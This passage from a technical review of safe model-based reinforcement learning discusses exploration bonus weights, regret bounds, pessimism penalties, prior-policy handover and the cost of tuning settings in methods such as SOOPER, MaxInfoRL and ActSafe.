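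The theoretical weight avoids the trap at λ = 2 because its factor β_n keeps growing, so an agent that had settled on the loop would eventually start weaving again.

The proof bounds regret for bonus weights at or above their theoretical values, and the bound grows at most in proportion to the weight. A weight ten times its theoretical value can make the bound ten times larger, but average regret still tends to zero as the number of episodes grows. The bound doesn't help to choose a weight for 200 episodes, because at that point it exceeds the largest possible loss for every weight it covers. The theorem gives no bound for weights as small as those in the experiments.

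Wendl and colleagues call the weaker dependence at large N consistent with sublinear regret. That is correct, but a regret curve from one task cannot establish a growth rate. For example, 10√N and 9√N + 0.1N differ by less than 5 per cent between 50 and 200 episodes, although only the first is sublinear. After a million episodes, they are 10,000 and 109,000. Measuring regret also requires an estimate of π*'s return per episode. If that estimate is too high by 0.1, it adds 0.1N to the measured regret, so even a sublinear curve would eventually appear linear.

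### Evidence from other methods with a bonus

Most evidence from other tasks comes from comparing one bonus size with no bonus. Sukhija and colleagues added SOMBRL's bonus to three existing model-based methods, without a safety limit. On two simulated tasks with rare rewards (a car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill, and a version of the cart), only the agent with the bonus succeeded. On most tasks with camera images the bonus made little difference, but in the Atari game Venture the agent without the bonus scored nothing.

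Another test of the bonus used a remote-controlled car that had to drift into a parking position. In simulation, agents with and without the bonus did about equally well when the reward guided the car throughout. As the reward became sparser, the agent with the bonus did better than the other. On the real car, with a sparse reward, the agent without a bonus learned the manoeuvre in only one of five attempts and learned to stay where it was in the other four. The agent with the bonus learned the manoeuvre within 20 episodes. How much a small bonus reduces performance therefore depends on the reward function, so a size that works for one task may be too small for another.

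There is less evidence under a safety limit. The experiment in which ActSafe outperformed the bonus agent on the cart task with rare rewards did not compare bonus sizes. On the same task, a million steps of exploration were enough for ActSafe but not for OPAX, which has no safety limit. As and colleagues attribute this difference to the limit, which leaves ActSafe fewer states to explore. A safety limit may therefore also reduce the number of episodes that an overly large bonus wastes.

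### Setting the weight automatically

In SOMBRL's experiments, the agent adjusts the bonus weight during training. The method comes from Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024), in *MaxInfoRL*, where the agent learns its policy from real data and uses a dynamics model only to calculate the bonus. The bonus is an upper bound on the information a step yields,

I(s, a) = Σ_j ln( 1 + σ_j²(s, a) / σ² ),

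where σ_j is the epistemic uncertainty about the j-th predicted quantity and σ² is the noise variance. If the uncertainty is as large as the noise, the term is 0.69, and if it is a tenth as large, the term is 0.01.

The agent also keeps a target policy, a copy of its policy that follows the original with a delay. The current policy should gain at least as much information as the target policy would in the same states. The weight rises if it gains less and falls if it gains more. For example, if the current policy gains 0.3 per step and the target policy 0.5, a step size of 0.1 raises the weight by 0.02. The designer doesn't have to specify a desired amount of information, which would depend on the task and the learned model.

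Sukhija and colleagues compared MaxInfoRL with an agent that adds a normalised bonus to the task reward and with EIPO, a 2022 method that also adjusts the bonus's weight. EIPO requires a policy trained with the bonus to earn at least as much task reward as one trained without it. The pendulum, cart and walking tasks penalised large actions, which encourages an agent to do nothing. MaxInfoRL did best. EIPO's bonus weight quickly fell to zero, so its agent stopped exploring. Agents that explored first, then switched to the task reward, did better than EIPO and the normalised bonus, but the researchers had to tune the length of the exploration stage by hand.

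The main experiments on MaxInfoRL and SOMBRL have no safety limit, so they do not test whether this rule provides enough expansion. The rule could fail in the tyre example. If the current policy and its delayed copy both drive the loop, they gain the same information, so the weight does not increase. The agent then satisfies the rule without ever collecting the data it needs to use the gap. MaxInfoRL's regret proof covers only problems with a single choice, so it does not rule out this failure.

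Of the methods tested under a safety limit, SBSRL comes closest to automatic tuning because its uncertainty threshold forces the agent to leave a familiar loop. But it replaces one setting with another, since the designer still has to choose the threshold.

### More pessimism and more noise

On the same cart task, Wendl and colleagues varied λ_pessimism, the weight of the uncertainty penalty in the safety test. At higher values the agent consistently stayed within the limit. It earned more reward at lower values, but they report no significant loss from greater pessimism. Some loss is likely, because with a larger penalty more actions fail the test and the prior policy takes control more often.

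The regret bound suggests a much stronger effect than the one seen on the cart, since doubling λ_pessimism can multiply the bound by 64. The theory also implies that a more pessimistic agent needs a larger bonus, because the test initially blocks more of what π* would do. Wendl and colleagues report separate tests of pessimism and bonus size, which cannot show whether the bonus needed increases with pessimism.

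Pessimism mattered more in a test of ActSafe where the dynamics changed during training. The agent explored a simulated navigation task for 300,000 steps before As and colleagues changed the strength of the motors and the damping of the floor. Without pessimism and the log-barrier optimiser, the agent did not always stay within the limit after the change. With pessimism, it sometimes earned less reward. ActSafe's image-based version also adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the cost. As and colleagues treat this multiple as a setting to tune, although a theoretical value exists.

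Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER with random noise in its commands at six levels up to 0.25. They attribute its tolerance of this noise to sufficiently cautious priors, so the result depends on how much of the budget the priors left unused. If a prior's expected cost had been just below the limit without noise, a small increase in that cost could have made the prior unsafe.

### What the prior and the handover contribute

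Wendl and colleagues also trained three priors for a navigation task, each for a different gap between the simulator and the true dynamics. The priors differed in caution and initial reward, but SOOPER stayed within the limit with all three and eventually reached about the same, near-optimal reward.

The theory predicts this only if each prior can bring the robot back to safety from every point on the best route. All three priors were cautious enough for their gap, so the test does not show what happens when a prior breaks this assumption. The test also did not isolate the effect of randomness in the prior's actions, even though the regret bound depends exponentially on that randomness.

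Another experiment changed the planning MDP so that simulated trajectories no longer ended at the handover to the prior policy. On the cart and the simulated race car, costs stayed high with this change but fell during training with the normal version. The normal agent also used the prior policy less and less. The high costs were not necessarily violations, because the safety test was still active and allows costs up to the budget.

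This result agrees with the regret proof, which relies on ending simulated drives early. Without these early endings, the agent may plan a drive that the safety test will interrupt. For example, a reckless route through the tyres might earn 9 in simulation but only 3 on the real car, where the prior policy takes over halfway. The agent would keep choosing this route over a loop worth 5 because its simulated drives never include the handover.

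In the code, the prior serves as the backup, and the learned policy starts from a copy of it. Wendl and colleagues separated these two uses in a navigation task where they halved the radius of the goal from 0.3 to 0.15. The prior came from the version with the larger goal. They allowed each agent 200 episodes.

| Starting policy | Backup | Result after 200 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the prior | Prior | Learned fastest |
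| Copy of the prior | Hand-written braking | Met the limit but learned more slowly |
| Untrained | Prior | Did not converge |
| Untrained | Hand-written braking | Did not converge |

Starting from the prior made the larger difference, since neither untrained policy learned the task in time. The theorem does not account for this because it assumes that the agent finds the exact maximum of its objective, wherever the search begins. The comparison between the backups is less clear because the agent in the second row used SAILR's intervention rule instead of SOOPER's. Its slower learning could be due to the braking, the rule or both.

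### The cost of choosing the settings

R(N) includes only the reward lost in one run with fixed settings. If an engineer finds those settings through trial runs on the real machine, R(N) leaves out the reward lost in the trials. Suppose someone tries the four bonus weights in the table above for 100 episodes each, starting afresh every time. The trials lose 406, 60, 264 and 600 units of reward, or 1,330 in total. A final run of 100 episodes with λ = 5 loses another 60, and the reported regret includes only that 60. Using λ = 20 for all 500 episodes without tuning would have lost 264.

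Keeping the data from one trial to the next would reduce the loss, but the later weights would then benefit from what the car learned under the earlier ones, making the comparison unfair.

The safety guarantee also applies to each run separately. With δ = 0.05, the four trials and the final run can have a combined failure probability of up to 25 per cent. Setting δ to 0.01 for each run lowers this limit to 5 per cent. In the earlier Gaussian process example, this widens the error bounds only from 1.53 to 1.56 standard deviations. Trying different bonus sizes should therefore add little risk where the safety theorem holds, because the theorem applies to any learned policy.

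Tuning λ_pessimism is more dangerous, because this parameter determines which actions the test allows. To find the lowest safe value by experiment, one has to lower it until the machine exceeds its limit. Stopping earlier avoids this, but then nobody knows how much the remaining pessimism reduces the reward.

An alternative is to tune in simulation, where collisions and lost reward do no harm. Many users of SOOPER will already have a simulator from training the prior. The parking experiment by Sukhija and colleagues gives some support for this approach. When the reward was sparse, the agent needed a bonus in simulation, and the same held on the real car. However, the experiment compared only two settings and had no safety limit.

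A bonus size found in simulation is likely to transfer better than a value for λ_pessimism. A bonus that is somewhat too large wastes some of the real car's episodes, while a λ_pessimism that is too small can let the car exceed its limit. A simulator that doesn't model skidding would favour a small λ_pessimism, since fast turns would look harmless. After their test with changed dynamics, As and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which the agent needs more pessimism when the simulator is less faithful.

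An engineer can allow for this by tuning across several versions of the simulator. The engineer trains the prior in one version, lets SOOPER continue learning in another, and repeats this for many pairs. The engineer can then choose the bonus size with the lowest average regret, while λ_pessimism should be high enough for the worst pair. The number of episodes should match the plan for the real machine, because the best bonus for 1,000 episodes may explore too much for 100.

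Without a simulator, the engineer could run the trials in a model fitted to recorded data. But such a model, like a prior trained on those data, can be wrong about situations the data don't cover, so a dangerously low λ_pessimism could pass every trial.
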